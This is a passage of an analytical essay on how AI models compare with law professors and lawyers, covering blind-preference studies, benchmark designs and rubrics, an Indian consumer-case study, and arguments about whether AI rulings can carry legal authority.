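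Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems answered all forty questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, relied on its training alone. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but could retrieve passages from the casebook. The researchers prompted both to answer like a professor in office hours, in about 90 words and never more than 155, lengths they took from sample answers the professors had supplied.

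Finally, in August 2025, the professors evaluated the answers. They saw a question with two anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie and never saw their own answers, but they could flag any answer as harmful to learning. Together they made 2,918 comparisons. In trial runs, one comparison took about 45 seconds.

### The professors' preferences

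The models' average win rate against the professors was 75.33%, with Gemini at 75.92% and NotebookLM at 74.75%. The best professor won 51.15% of the time against the two systems, and the weakest won 2.96%. All sixteen evaluators preferred the models' answers overall, each choosing them in at least 56% of cases.

Gemini and NotebookLM won almost as often on questions that required applying a rule as on questions that required stating one. Gemini won 77.17% of its comparisons on recalling cases and code and 74.24% on hypotheticals, and NotebookLM won 76.80% and 72.69%. If models knew the law but lacked judgment, the drop should have been larger. The LexGenius results were very different, with DeepSeek-R1's gap widest on applying the law.

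However, the professors who wrote the questions labeled eight of the ten hypotheticals as having a clear answer. They labeled only ten of the forty questions as having an unclear answer, either because the legal standard was vague or because authority was missing or in conflict, and six of those ten were policy questions. Salinas and colleagues found no significant differences between the labels, but with so few questions of this kind, they could easily have missed one. The result is good evidence that models can apply contract rules to invented facts, but weaker evidence about questions like the tenant's.

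The models' answers also seemed safer. Evaluators flagged answers as harmful if they were likely to hinder a student's learning, a much milder harm than losing a client's case. The researchers calculated the share of evaluators who flagged each answer, then averaged those shares across all answers from the same source. The resulting harm rate was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors. Individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one had a lower rate than either model.

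### Ranking answers with the Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate takes no account of who the opponents were, and in this study no professor's answer ever faced another professor's. Salinas and colleagues therefore also used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single number for strength and predicts each contest from the difference:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's strength − A's strength))

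Here *e* is the constant 2.718. Suppose Gemini has a strength of 2.2, Professor A 1.1 and Professor B 0:

- Gemini beats Professor A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.1 − 2.2)) = 0.75.
- Gemini beats Professor B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0 − 2.2)) = 0.90.

The same numbers imply that Professor A would beat Professor B 75% of the time, although nobody compared the two. In practice, software works backward from the recorded wins and losses to find the strengths that make them most likely.

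By this method Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. Access to the casebook did not help NotebookLM, which won only about 40% of its direct comparisons with Gemini. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini was already strong in first-year contract law, and that including whole chapters of a casebook may have made the useful passages hard to find. Bradley–Terry strengths are relative, so an answer can score highly by beating the others in the pool even if all of them are poor.

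### Whether the professors shared a standard

Expert judgment can define quality only if experts roughly agree. Salinas and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, that at least two evaluators had seen. Two evaluators made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on recall of cases and code, and 65% on hypotheticals and doctrine.

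They compared these figures with the lowest agreement that is arithmetically possible given how often evaluators preferred Gemini. If evaluators prefer it 76% of the time, that minimum is 52%. They read anything well above the minimum as a sign of a shared professional standard, but chance alone can produce agreement well above it. Two professors who each picked Gemini at random 76% of the time would both pick Gemini in 58% of cases (0.76 × 0.76) and both pick the colleague in 6% (0.24 × 0.24), so they would agree 64% of the time. The 65% agreement on hypotheticals is therefore close to chance. The 77% agreement on policy questions is well above chance, even though those questions had the least settled answers.

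Another of their findings is better evidence that the evaluators shared a standard. Evaluators were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's when the other evaluators rated that colleague highly. The professors who wrote the best answers also judged the models no more harshly than the other professors did. They might have been harsher if the models' answers had flaws that only the best professors could see.

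The professors may still have agreed only because they shared a superficial preference, such as one for polished prose. To test this, the researchers measured seven features of each answer, including its length, organization, readability, confidence of tone and number of legal references, and used these alone to predict which answer would win. Longer answers won more often, while answers that were easier to read or used more teaching devices, such as questions to the student, won less often. The models won more often than predicted, so style accounts for only part of their advantage.

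In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko, the Stanford law professor who led the study, attributes the result to the models' answers being more complete. They covered "exceptions of exceptions", he says, while the professors went straight to the point. That is a real difference in content, but it is hard for a person to give a complete answer in three minutes without research, so some of the gap may reflect time pressure rather than judgment. Volokh would presumably reply that students in office hours get the three-minute answer too.

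### Extending the ranking to 2026 models

By the time the study appeared, Google and its competitors had released newer models. Asking the professors again would have been expensive, so Salinas and colleagues used a model grader, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, after checking it against the professors on 754 pairs of answers. They compared each professor's votes with the majority vote of the other professors. Maverick agreed with the majority as often as the professor with the highest agreement rate did.

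Maverick then judged 42,652 comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the professors had evaluated themselves, came third, ahead of a close group of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the weakest model, and the professors ranked below every model. Nyarko says the gap between people and AI grows as models improve. That is broadly true of this ranking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro placed below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers guess that this may be because Google stopped tuning its models for teaching.

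The check on Maverick used only answers from professors and the two Google systems, so it provides little evidence about whether Maverick can rank Claude against ChatGPT. Salinas and colleagues themselves trust the broad pattern more than the exact order. Nyarko already calls Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.4 outdated.

### Objections to the professors' verdict

The study covers short answers to students in one subject. Each question came with its facts already sorted. There was no client who might forget to mention the printed notice, no case file to read and no opponent, and no one's home depended on the answer. Salinas and colleagues also accept that two opposing answers can be equally good if both are well reasoned, so an evaluator could prefer a model's answer on "good cause" because it sets out both sides clearly, whichever side it ends on. This makes the study a better test of how well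 a model explains a trade-off between values than of how well it decides one.

The sixteen professors were not typical either. Six (38%) taught at the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all sixty, and fifteen had tenure. This could make the models' performance more impressive, since they were compared with a strong group, but the standard in question is that group's standard.

Other law professors had reached a more negative conclusion a year earlier. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and three colleagues, whose work is presented in TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, were worried about the accuracy of AI answers to students. They uploaded a patent law casebook into models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked dozens of questions about it, according to *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Embed ChatGPT Into College Students' Lives* (2025). All three companies' models made "significant"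 legal errors that could be "harmful for learning". Jonathan Masur, one of the four professors, called this "a good way to lead students astray".

Salinas and colleagues reply that the two studies measured different things. Theirs asked which of two answers an expert prefers, included professors' answers for comparison, and used models trained to reason before they answer. The comparison with professors seems the most important difference. Counting a model's errors can't show that it falls below the professional standard unless someone counts the professors' errors too, and in contract law the professors' answers drew more than three times as many harm flags as the models' answers. But the answer an expert prefers can still be wrong. Nyarko acknowledges the weaker results in patent law and wants more research before anyone generalizes, although he expects his findings to carry over to many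 areas of law.

Researchers also disagree about whether preference is a good measure of legal quality. In *JudgmentBench*, a project from Nyarko's lab, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks from commercial practice. Practicing attorneys then compared the work in pairs and scored it against a rubric. The ranking from the comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, while the ranking from the rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that the prompts made every aspect of an answer better or worse together. Real answers tend to differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences.

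Commentators mostly disputed what the result implies. Boston, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, calls the result provocative but denies that it proves AI "understands law". TaxProf Blog's *Law Professors Prefer AI Answers* (2026) notes that students may not learn as well from the AI answers. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure learning and recommend randomized trials in real courses.

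Nyarko's experience suggests that the result doesn't extend to long documents without extra work. When his team had a Claude Opus model draft a company charter from a list of agreed terms, the draft looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts, but a colleague who specializes in venture financing called it "total trash, basically". After about a week of adding structure and supplying an industry template, the team got drafts that specialists considered high quality, though Nyarko says this evidence is anecdotal. The first draft matters for Volokh's test because a panel of contracts professors might have passed it.

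### Five tasks in an Indian consumer case

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five models with a lawyer who had one year's experience, using work that a junior lawyer might do. Each was given five tasks based on a consumer dispute about an insect in a customer's drink. The models, chosen in April 2024, were ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 2. The lawyer had six hours for each task and could not use AI. Law students then rated the anonymous results from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness.

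| Task | Highest rated | The junior lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the issues and summarizing the case | Claude 3 | Last of six |
| Drafting the complaint | Claude 3 | Close second, at about 3.9 |
| Advising the client by email | GPT-4 | Last of six |
| Finding relevant cases | The junior lawyer | First |
| Writing the judgment | Claude 3 | Last on accuracy and comprehensiveness |

A manual check of the models' research found that every case they supplied either did not exist or did not apply to the facts. Hemrajani suspects that their training data included little Indian case law. Their answers also had to come mostly from that data, since only Gemini could search the internet.

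His account of drafting is inconsistent. He says in the abstract that models "excel in drafting and issue spotting", often matching or beating human work. But in the detailed results, only Claude 3 scored above the lawyer, while ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 scored between 3.2 and 3.6. The discussion lists drafting among the tasks where the human did better, and the students praised the lawyer for anticipating the hotel's defenses and including details such as medical records. The scores support a narrower claim, that the best of five models in 2024 drafted a complaint about as well as one junior lawyer.

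The study seems to have attracted no published criticism, but Hemrajani acknowledges that he compared the models with only one lawyer, used a convenience sample of 50 students, and tested models that developers had already replaced when he wrote. The sample may have been smaller for some questions, since he reports that 18 students, or 55%, mistook GPT-4's advice for a human's, which implies 33 respondents. He also suspects that the models' long answers made the lawyer's concise ones look thin. This may reflect a weakness in the lawyer's work or the students' taste, and a client in a hurry might well have preferred the shorter answers.

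The scores for writing a judgment are hard to reconcile with the Polish exam, where specialists failed all three models on a similar task. The Indian case had simpler facts and law, but it was also graded by students rather than specialists. One student praised Claude 3's judgment because it "accurately recalls case law", although none of the cases Claude 3 had offered in the research task was usable. Hemrajani mentions checking citations manually only for that research task, so the students' high marks for accuracy in the judgments may partly reflect how convincing the citations looked.

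## The view that a model should not decide cases, however good its answers

Better tests could show whether a model decides cases like the tenant's as well as a good judge does, but not whether a court should let it decide them. Some legal scholars would object even if the model's rulings were better than the judge's, because they think a ruling gets its legal authority partly from being made by a person.

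Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this question from the "easy" problems of AI in law. He takes the terms from the philosopher David Chalmers's work on consciousness. A problem is easy in this sense if people can imagine what a solution would look like, however difficult it would be to achieve. Opacity is easy because developers can document how a system works, auditors can inspect it, and legislators can require disclosure. Bias is less straightforward, since making a system fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another, but Avery still counts it as easy because people can say what success would require.

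The hard problem is whether law made by a machine can have the authority of law made by people. Suppose a judge thinks through the tenant's case and writes an opinion, and a model independently produces the same opinion word for word. Avery asks whether the model's version would be law in the same sense. He notes that most people don't mind how a machine does mathematics as long as its answers are correct. Law may be different if its authority depends on how people make it.

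Avery first considers how people respond to law, borrowing Donald Regan's idea that law has a "halo", a felt claim to respect. He then imagines two apples that are indistinguishable except that one gives people no sense that it is food or worth keeping. He thinks a reasonable observer might conclude that this one is not really an apple. Likewise, if people do not respond to a machine's ruling as law, perhaps it isn't law.

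This analogy is flawed because people's responses can be mistaken. If a town refused to respect the rulings of its first female judge, those rulings would still be law and the town would be wrong. Legal positivists, who hold that a law's validity depends on its official source, could likewise say that a model's rulings on late appeals would be valid if the legislature authorized it to make them. Avery accepts that such rulings could be valid, but he is asking about legitimacy, by which he means that people see the law as fair and therefore trust and comply with it. Surveys can measure legitimacy in that sense, but they cannot show that people are right to withhold it. To show that, Avery needs the two arguments he collects from other scholars.

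### The argument from deliberation

Aristotle, Jürgen Habermas and the law professor Frank Pasquale all treat law, in different ways, as something people do together by giving each other reasons. Avery's argument from this idea has two premises:

1. A ruling has the full authority of law only if it comes from a practice in which people hear each other's arguments, answer them and take responsibility for their answers.
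2. A model can write out reasons, but it cannot hear a person in this sense or take responsibility for what it writes.
3. Therefore, a model's ruling lacks the full authority of law, even if it is correct.

Avery gives the example of a woman who goes to a small claims court to contest a fine. An AI system processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns a correct written decision. He thinks she was also entitled to a hearing in which someone listened to her, explained how her arguments affected the outcome, and took responsibility for the explanation.

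The argument depends on its first premise, that deliberation is part of what makes something law. Almost everyone agrees that hearings are useful because they bring out facts and expose mistakes. If that were their only value, a model that made fewer mistakes without a hearing would be an improvement. Avery supports the premise mainly by showing how many thinkers have believed it.

The first premise also risks making the argument circular. Avery himself warns that defining law as an essentially human practice would assume the conclusion, and the argument comes close to doing this if "people" means human beings. If "people" means anyone who can hear and answer arguments, the second premise needs more support, because a model can already reply to every point the tenant raises, perhaps more fully than a busy judge.

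A judge's responsibility for a ruling is harder to replace. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a paper on a survey in Kenya, points out that a robot judge has no job, promotion or reputation to lose. A court could make an official answerable for the model's rulings, but that official would not have weighed the tenant's arguments, so she still could not ask the person responsible why she lost.

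One reply is that the parties can consent to a machine's decision. Two companies that send a contract dispute to a private arbitrator already give up a public judge, usually to save time or money, and their agreement gives the arbitrator authority over them. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner raised the prospect that AI will gain ground in private arbitration before it does in the courts, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed a platform. Consent is a good answer when both sides could have refused, but not when the tenant "agreed" through a clause in a lease she had to sign to get the apartment. Two parties also cannot consent for everyone else, so their agreement could not give a model the authority to set a precedent for other tenants.

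Another reply is that it may be enough for a model to decide first, if anyone unhappy with the result can have a hearing before a judge. This would satisfy the first premise for everyone who appealed, and it might give judges more time for each case. But the tenant's trouble started when she missed an appeal deadline. People who don't know their rights, or who get bad information from a clerk, would often be left with the model's ruling.

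The judge on appeal would also have to reconsider the case properly. Avery cites 2025 research by Salatino and colleagues as evidence that people tend to defer to AI in morally complex decisions and feel less responsible for the result. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) similarly warns that when judges use models as aids, the human in the loop "can only do so much". An appeal in which the judge hears the tenant before reading the model's ruling would therefore answer Avery's argument better than one in which the judge only checks the ruling for errors.

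### The argument from first-person judgment

Avery takes his other argument mainly from the legal scholar Joshua Davis. It concerns the mind of whoever decides:

1. When the law leaves a question open, deciding it requires moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment requires a first-person point of view, from which the judge treats reasons as her own, can be persuaded and can accept blame.
3. A model has no such point of view.
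4. Therefore, a model can only imitate the judgment that open questions require, and its rulings on them lack authority.

The first premise limits the argument's scope. Avery supports it with H.L.A. Hart's account of cases that the rules don't settle, where a judge has to use discretion. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still let a model reject plainly late appeals, as long as a person decided what counts as good cause.

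Philosophers have debated the third premise the most. Avery illustrates it with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and follows an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to one another. The person's replies look like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. On this view, a model likewise produces its opinion about the tenant without understanding it.

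Daniel Dennett, by contrast, suggested that consciousness may itself be an illusion produced by information processing, in which case a model's lack of it might matter less. Avery answers that people at least live inside the illusion and accept praise and blame, whereas AI systems, in his experience, do not claim to. This answer is weak because developers could train a model to claim almost anything. Avery also acknowledges in a footnote that AI might already be conscious without anyone realizing it.

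But the second premise matters most, because even if everyone agreed that models have no inner life, this would disqualify them only if a judge needed one. The premise also combines several abilities that may not go together. A model's ruling can change when a lawyer adds a good argument, so it can respond to persuasion, at least in a limited sense. Accepting blame is different, because it is hard to see what blaming a model would achieve if it could not feel the blame.

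Legislatures are a possible counterexample to Davis's argument, since they make binding law without having a single mind. The Kenyan researchers use a similar comparison when they discuss whether a model's text could count as adjudication. Someone who accepts Davis's argument can reply that every legislator is a person who can take responsibility for their reasons and accept blame. The comparison therefore suggests that a law can be made without a single mind behind it, but it doesn't show that a law can be made without any minds.

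A more political version of the argument doesn't rely on consciousness. Avery cites Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy, whoever passes judgment should also be subject to the law. A judge who reads "good cause" strictly could one day miss a deadline herself. Few judges are likely to face eviction, so the protection is partly symbolic, but a model can't be evicted at all, however good its answers. This version seems stronger than the one about consciousness because it depends on what citizens owe each other, so we can assess it without settling what goes on inside a model.

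### Close cases and disagreement between judges

A more accurate judge would not help in a stalemate like the one in Alexy's formula, because there is no right answer to find. Posner said that in such cases he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People could argue about a model's choice too, but presumably the advantage of a human judge is that they can take part in the argument and might decide the next case differently because of it.

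Disagreement between judges may be valuable for the same reason. If two judges disagree about whether a clerk's error excuses a late appeal, lawyers can expect each judge to hold the same view in later cases, and can try to change it. The four dissenters in *Bowles* lost, but they left an argument that Congress or a later court could take up. An article on Slaw, a Canadian legal website, treats this variety as a strength of the common law, which develops as judges work through hard problems in different ways.

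A model can also give different answers to the same question. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached different legal conclusions from identical prompts. It calls this random noise, whereas human inconsistency tends to follow patterns with identifiable causes. If a model excuses the tenant's delay on one run and not on the next, neither answer is a position that anyone holds, and her lawyer cannot point to any change in the case that explains the difference.

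Some scholars go further and argue that the law gives discretion to the particular judge who hears a case, and that this judge has to think the case through instead of copying earlier decisions. They say a model trained on past rulings can only supply the most likely outcome or a random one. That fairly describes software that predicts outcomes from past cases, but it fits current models less well, because they can write out the considerations on each side of a new case before choosing. Experiments can test whether they weigh those considerations soundly, which is a question about quality.

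Not all human disagreement is valuable. The National Law Review article's own example of a human pattern is the correlation between judges' political views and their decisions. A tenant might well prefer random noise to a judge who leans toward landlords, because the noise favors nobody. *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* (2026) argues more broadly that the predominant style of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. The case for human disagreement is therefore strongest where judges openly state the reasons that moved them, as the *Bowles* dissenters appear to have done, and weakest where mood or politics drove the decision.

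### How people see rulings made with AI

Avery thinks the public already senses the hard problem. His evidence comes from an earlier article, *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025), which reports a survey and two experiments, one about court rulings and one about statutes. In the scenario he describes, a court interprets a law about the use of a public park. The court either deliberates alone, uses AI for research, or has AI do the research and write the opinion, which the court then merely approves. The text of the ruling is the same in all three versions.

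Participants rated the ruling's moral authority, its power to shape moral beliefs and its connection to social norms. They rated it highest when the court worked alone, lower when AI did the research, and lowest when AI also wrote the opinion. Their ratings of statutes followed the same order. The text never changed, so they must have been reacting to how the court or legislature produced it.

In the abstract of the 2025 article, Avery calls this answer "clear and unequivocal". He is more careful in the 2026 essay, where he says the studies are few, rely mainly on surveys, have modest samples and cover a limited range of jurisdictions. The essay gives the order of the ratings but not how far apart they are, which matters a great deal to a court deciding whether to use AI. The scenario also doesn't involve an AI judge, because a human court approves the ruling in every version.

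Other American surveys have found similar results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions and 56% did not. It also summarizes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng that asked directly about AI making judicial decisions. People generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI more than the majority did, possibly because people who expect unfair treatment from human judges have less to lose if a machine decides instead.

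The Kenyan survey had a different result. The researchers recruited 2,246 people to represent the country by age, gender and region, and each read four short cases. In one, a rule meant to prevent injuries to shoppers bans riding a bodaboda, a bicycle or motorcycle taxi, inside a shopping mall. Martin rides his into the mall to stop a violent attack, and the authorities charge him with breaking the rule. The court decides that he did or did not violate it, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program". Participants rated how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from 1 to 5.

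The average was 3.49 when the court relied on the program and 3.51 when it relied on the human researcher. The researchers had predicted in advance that they would find no difference, and the data were about 25 times more likely if the type of assistant made no difference than if it did. In one of the four cases, about sleeping in a train station, people rated the program's version 0.12 points lower, but one small difference among four cases could easily be chance. The court's decision mattered more, with people giving an average of 3.59 to rulings that followed a rule's purpose and 3.40 to rulings that followed its text.

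It is tempting to conclude that Kenyans accept AI in court and Americans don't, but the two experiments made different comparisons.

| What the court relied on | Avery's experiment on rulings | Kenyan survey |
|---|---|---|
| Its own deliberation only | Highest rating | Not tested |
| Research by a human | Not tested | 3.51 |
| Research by AI or a computer program | Lower | 3.49 |
| Research and drafting by AI | Lowest | Not tested |

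Avery compared AI with a judge working alone, while the Kenyan researchers compared a program with a human assistant. Avery's participants may therefore have objected to the judge delegating work, whether to AI or to a person. If he had added a version in which a law clerk wrote the opinion and the judge merely approved it, they might have rated that lower too. The Kenyan comparison is more useful for courts that already employ clerks, but it provides little evidence about AI judges, since the court made the final decision in every case. The researchers note earlier evidence that people see machine judges as less legitimate than human ones in disputes about facts, and they leave the legitimacy of AI judges in legal interpretation to future research.

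Perceptions of legitimacy can also change, and Avery acknowledges that they may be easier to change than people imagine. He cites research showing that the U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage altered what people believed about social norms. A law authorizing AI rulings might likewise make them seem more normal, although a few well-publicized mistakes could do the opposite. Critics object that courts have adopted AI without any measurable loss of trust. Avery replies that adoption is at an early stage and that much of it is hidden from the public. His reply is reasonable, but it also means that most people in these surveys were probably judging something they had never experienced. People who have had a case decided with AI could better say whether they felt heard.

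Courts also lose legitimacy when they are slow or unaffordable. Kenya has a backlog of about 500,000 cases, and the Kenyan researchers cite an estimate that 1.5 billion people worldwide struggle to get justice in administrative, criminal or civil matters. Many of these people will wait years for the hearing that Avery describes, or never get one. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists a survey of court users in which over 70% favored AI in supporting roles, while only 27% thought the courts provided adequate help.

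Someone who accepts the argument from deliberation can answer that governments should hire more judges, and that cheap AI rulings would give them an excuse not to. This is a serious worry, but a tenant whose case is waiting now might prefer a model's ruling this month, with a right to a human hearing afterward, to a judge's ruling in two years. Neither Avery's scenario nor the Kenyan survey gave people that choice.

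## Why comparisons with human experts give different results

Published results on whether models match lawyers are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 43 points lower than Chinese legal professionals on applying the law, while American professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to their colleagues' about three-quarters of the time. The models, the law and the questions differed, but much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers designed the comparisons.

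In October 2025, the company Vals AI reported that four AI products had outscored practicing lawyers on a test of American legal research. On its newer test of the same skill, the best model in November 2026 got only 56% of the questions fully right. These results seem to conflict, but the older test gave partial credit and the newer one doesn't. Vals AI also reports no lawyers' scores on the newer test, so a lawyer might score higher or lower than 56%.

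### What each design can detect

Researchers have mostly used four designs, and each can answer a different question about the tenant's late appeal.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with an answer key | Whether the model knows settled law | Reasoning, and anything on which experts properly differ | Is day 32 outside a 30-day limit? |
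| Blind preference | Which of two answers experts would rather have | Whether either is good enough to use | Which of these two opinions on "good cause" is better? |
| Expert rubric | Which required points an answer covers or gets wrong | Good points that nobody listed | Does the opinion consider what the printed notice said? |
| Controlled experiment | Which facts change the decision | Whether they ought to change it | Does the outcome change if the tenant has a newborn? |

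Suppose 100 experienced judges read the tenant's file, and 60 would excuse her delay while 40 would not. An answer key has to mark one outcome as correct. If the key follows the majority, the judges average 60%, and a model that has only learned which outcome is more common scores 100%. If the key follows the minority, the same model scores zero. Neither score measures how well the model weighed the case, because the 40 judges may have reasoned as carefully as the 60.

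Benchmark builders usually leave out questions on which attorneys might disagree. For Vals AI's newer test, described in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues kept a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They acknowledge that this excludes judgment under uncertainty, negotiation and advising clients.

Under German law, an examiner in a professional exam may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, according to *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers. A weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points. A grader cannot apply this rule using only an answer key, because the key contains only the result.

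The question format can change the result even when the model and the exam stay the same. Nagl cites research that put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile on the American bar exam as a whole but the 42nd on its essays. In another study, GPT-4's help raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but had no effect on their essay results. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the format could also affect a newer model's results.

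When a judge compares two opinions blind, she may pick the one whose result she agrees with, although a judge who would dismiss the appeal can recognize that the opinion allowing it is better argued. Researchers could limit the effect of such agreement by pairing opinions that reach the same result.

A controlled experiment can compare judges and models without a correct answer to grade them against. Researchers give both groups the tenant's file in two versions that differ only in whether she has a newborn. If the judges excuse the delay more often in the newborn version and the models don't, sympathy influences the judges more than it influences the models. A formalist would count this in the models' favor, while someone who values equity might count it against them.

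### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts, that a good answer must meet. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 649 tasks in Chinese law, of which 473 came from real users' questions and 176 were exam-style. Experts wrote 12,337 criteria, an average of 19 per task. Each criterion tests one thing, has a yes-or-no answer and is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn.

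An invented rubric in this style for the tenant's case might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | True of this answer? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that day 32 is past the 30-day limit | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Explains that the court may accept a late appeal for good cause | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Considers whether the printed notice gave the right date | 6 | No | 0 |
| Weighs the landlord's reliance on the judgment | 6 | No | 0 |
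| Reaches a decision and gives a reason for it | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Claims that a clerk's mistake always extends a deadline | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer earns 12 of 30 points, or 40%. No criterion requires a particular outcome, so an opinion could earn full marks whether it allows or dismisses the appeal. This makes a rubric much better than an answer key for questions like this. But the fourth criterion requires only that the opinion weigh the landlord's interest, so an opinion could meet it while giving that interest an absurd weight.

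Rubrics can also penalize brevity. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three creditors claim the same car. The model earned 26 points for ranking them correctly and explaining why, but got nothing on the criteria that required citing particular articles of the Civil Code. A lawyer writing a quick email to a client might leave those citations out too.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored highest in their tests, at 75.21%, in a statistical tie with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview at 75.12%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.18% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.43%. Kimi did better on exam-style questions (81.59%) than on users' questions (72.84%), which contain messier facts. That fits the view that models know the law better than they apply it, although Claude and GPT-5.2 did slightly better on users' questions. The best score on the 117 hardest tasks was 51.30%, but low scores were guaranteed because the researchers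 picked tasks on which every model scored below 75%. They report no scores for lawyers, so these percentages don't show how the models compare with lawyers.

PRBench, a 2025 English-language benchmark, uses the same kind of single-point criteria. Chen and colleagues count 500 tasks in its legal part, all aimed at professionals, whereas LexRubric also covers questions from ordinary people. Drozdov and colleagues point out that benchmarks like PRBench generally don't test whether a model with search tools can produce a complete piece of research.

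The paper's own benchmark does test this and scores answers much more strictly. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, with an average of 9.4 criteria each, and included only criteria they considered necessary for a correct answer. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion and whose cited sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, earned 85.4% of the available points but had an all-pass rate of 42.9%.

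Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard with 55.77%, followed by three models tied at 55.29%. If the leaderboard uses the benchmark's 208 test questions, as seems likely from the percentages, the lead was one question. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.52%, although it leads Vals AI's LegalBench ranking with 88.56%. Two scores for the same model can differ even more on long assignments. Artificial Analysis lists a model that meets 94.4% of the criteria on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey but meets every criterion on only 20.8% of the tasks.

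Partial credit is probably the better guide for a lawyer who will check and finish the draft, and the all-pass rate is probably better for a client who will rely on it unchecked. The failures are often serious. Drozdov and colleagues found that models missed at least one of the most important criteria on 29.5% of questions, and these questions made up about 41% of all failures. But the all-pass rate depends heavily on how many criteria the attorneys set. Models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. Lawyers would presumably find the longer lists harder to satisfy too.

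The same benchmark gives some evidence about judgment. Models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents, and 29.9% of the others. Every model did worse on the reconciliation questions, and differences in the number of criteria or sources didn't explain the gap. The tenant's lawyer would have to reconcile authorities if one court had excused a clerk's error and another had not.

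### Which lawyers, how much time and what tools

The Vals Legal AI Report compares AI products with practicing lawyers. In the first edition, from February 2025, some AI products beat the lawyers at summarizing documents and analyzing transcripts, but the lawyers did better at editing contracts, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The lawyers also scored higher at research in EDGAR, the database of American company filings (70.1% to 55.2%), according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

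Vals AI published the second edition of *VLAIR*, which covers legal research, in October 2025. It seems to be the latest edition with a lawyer baseline, and its results are for products from July 2025. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four products, including ChatGPT, scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

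Another claim in the report is hard to reconcile with these totals. Vals AI says the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9 points. Those figures would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the actual lead was between 5 and 9. The 31 points may therefore describe only some of the comparisons, such as those with the best product on each question.

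The lead also depends on who the lawyers were. All came from one firm, which supplied people experienced in legal research. Vals AI presents their score as that of an average lawyer, but a sample from one firm can't show how much lawyers vary. If the Stanford researchers had recruited only their best professor, they would have reported a tie with the models.

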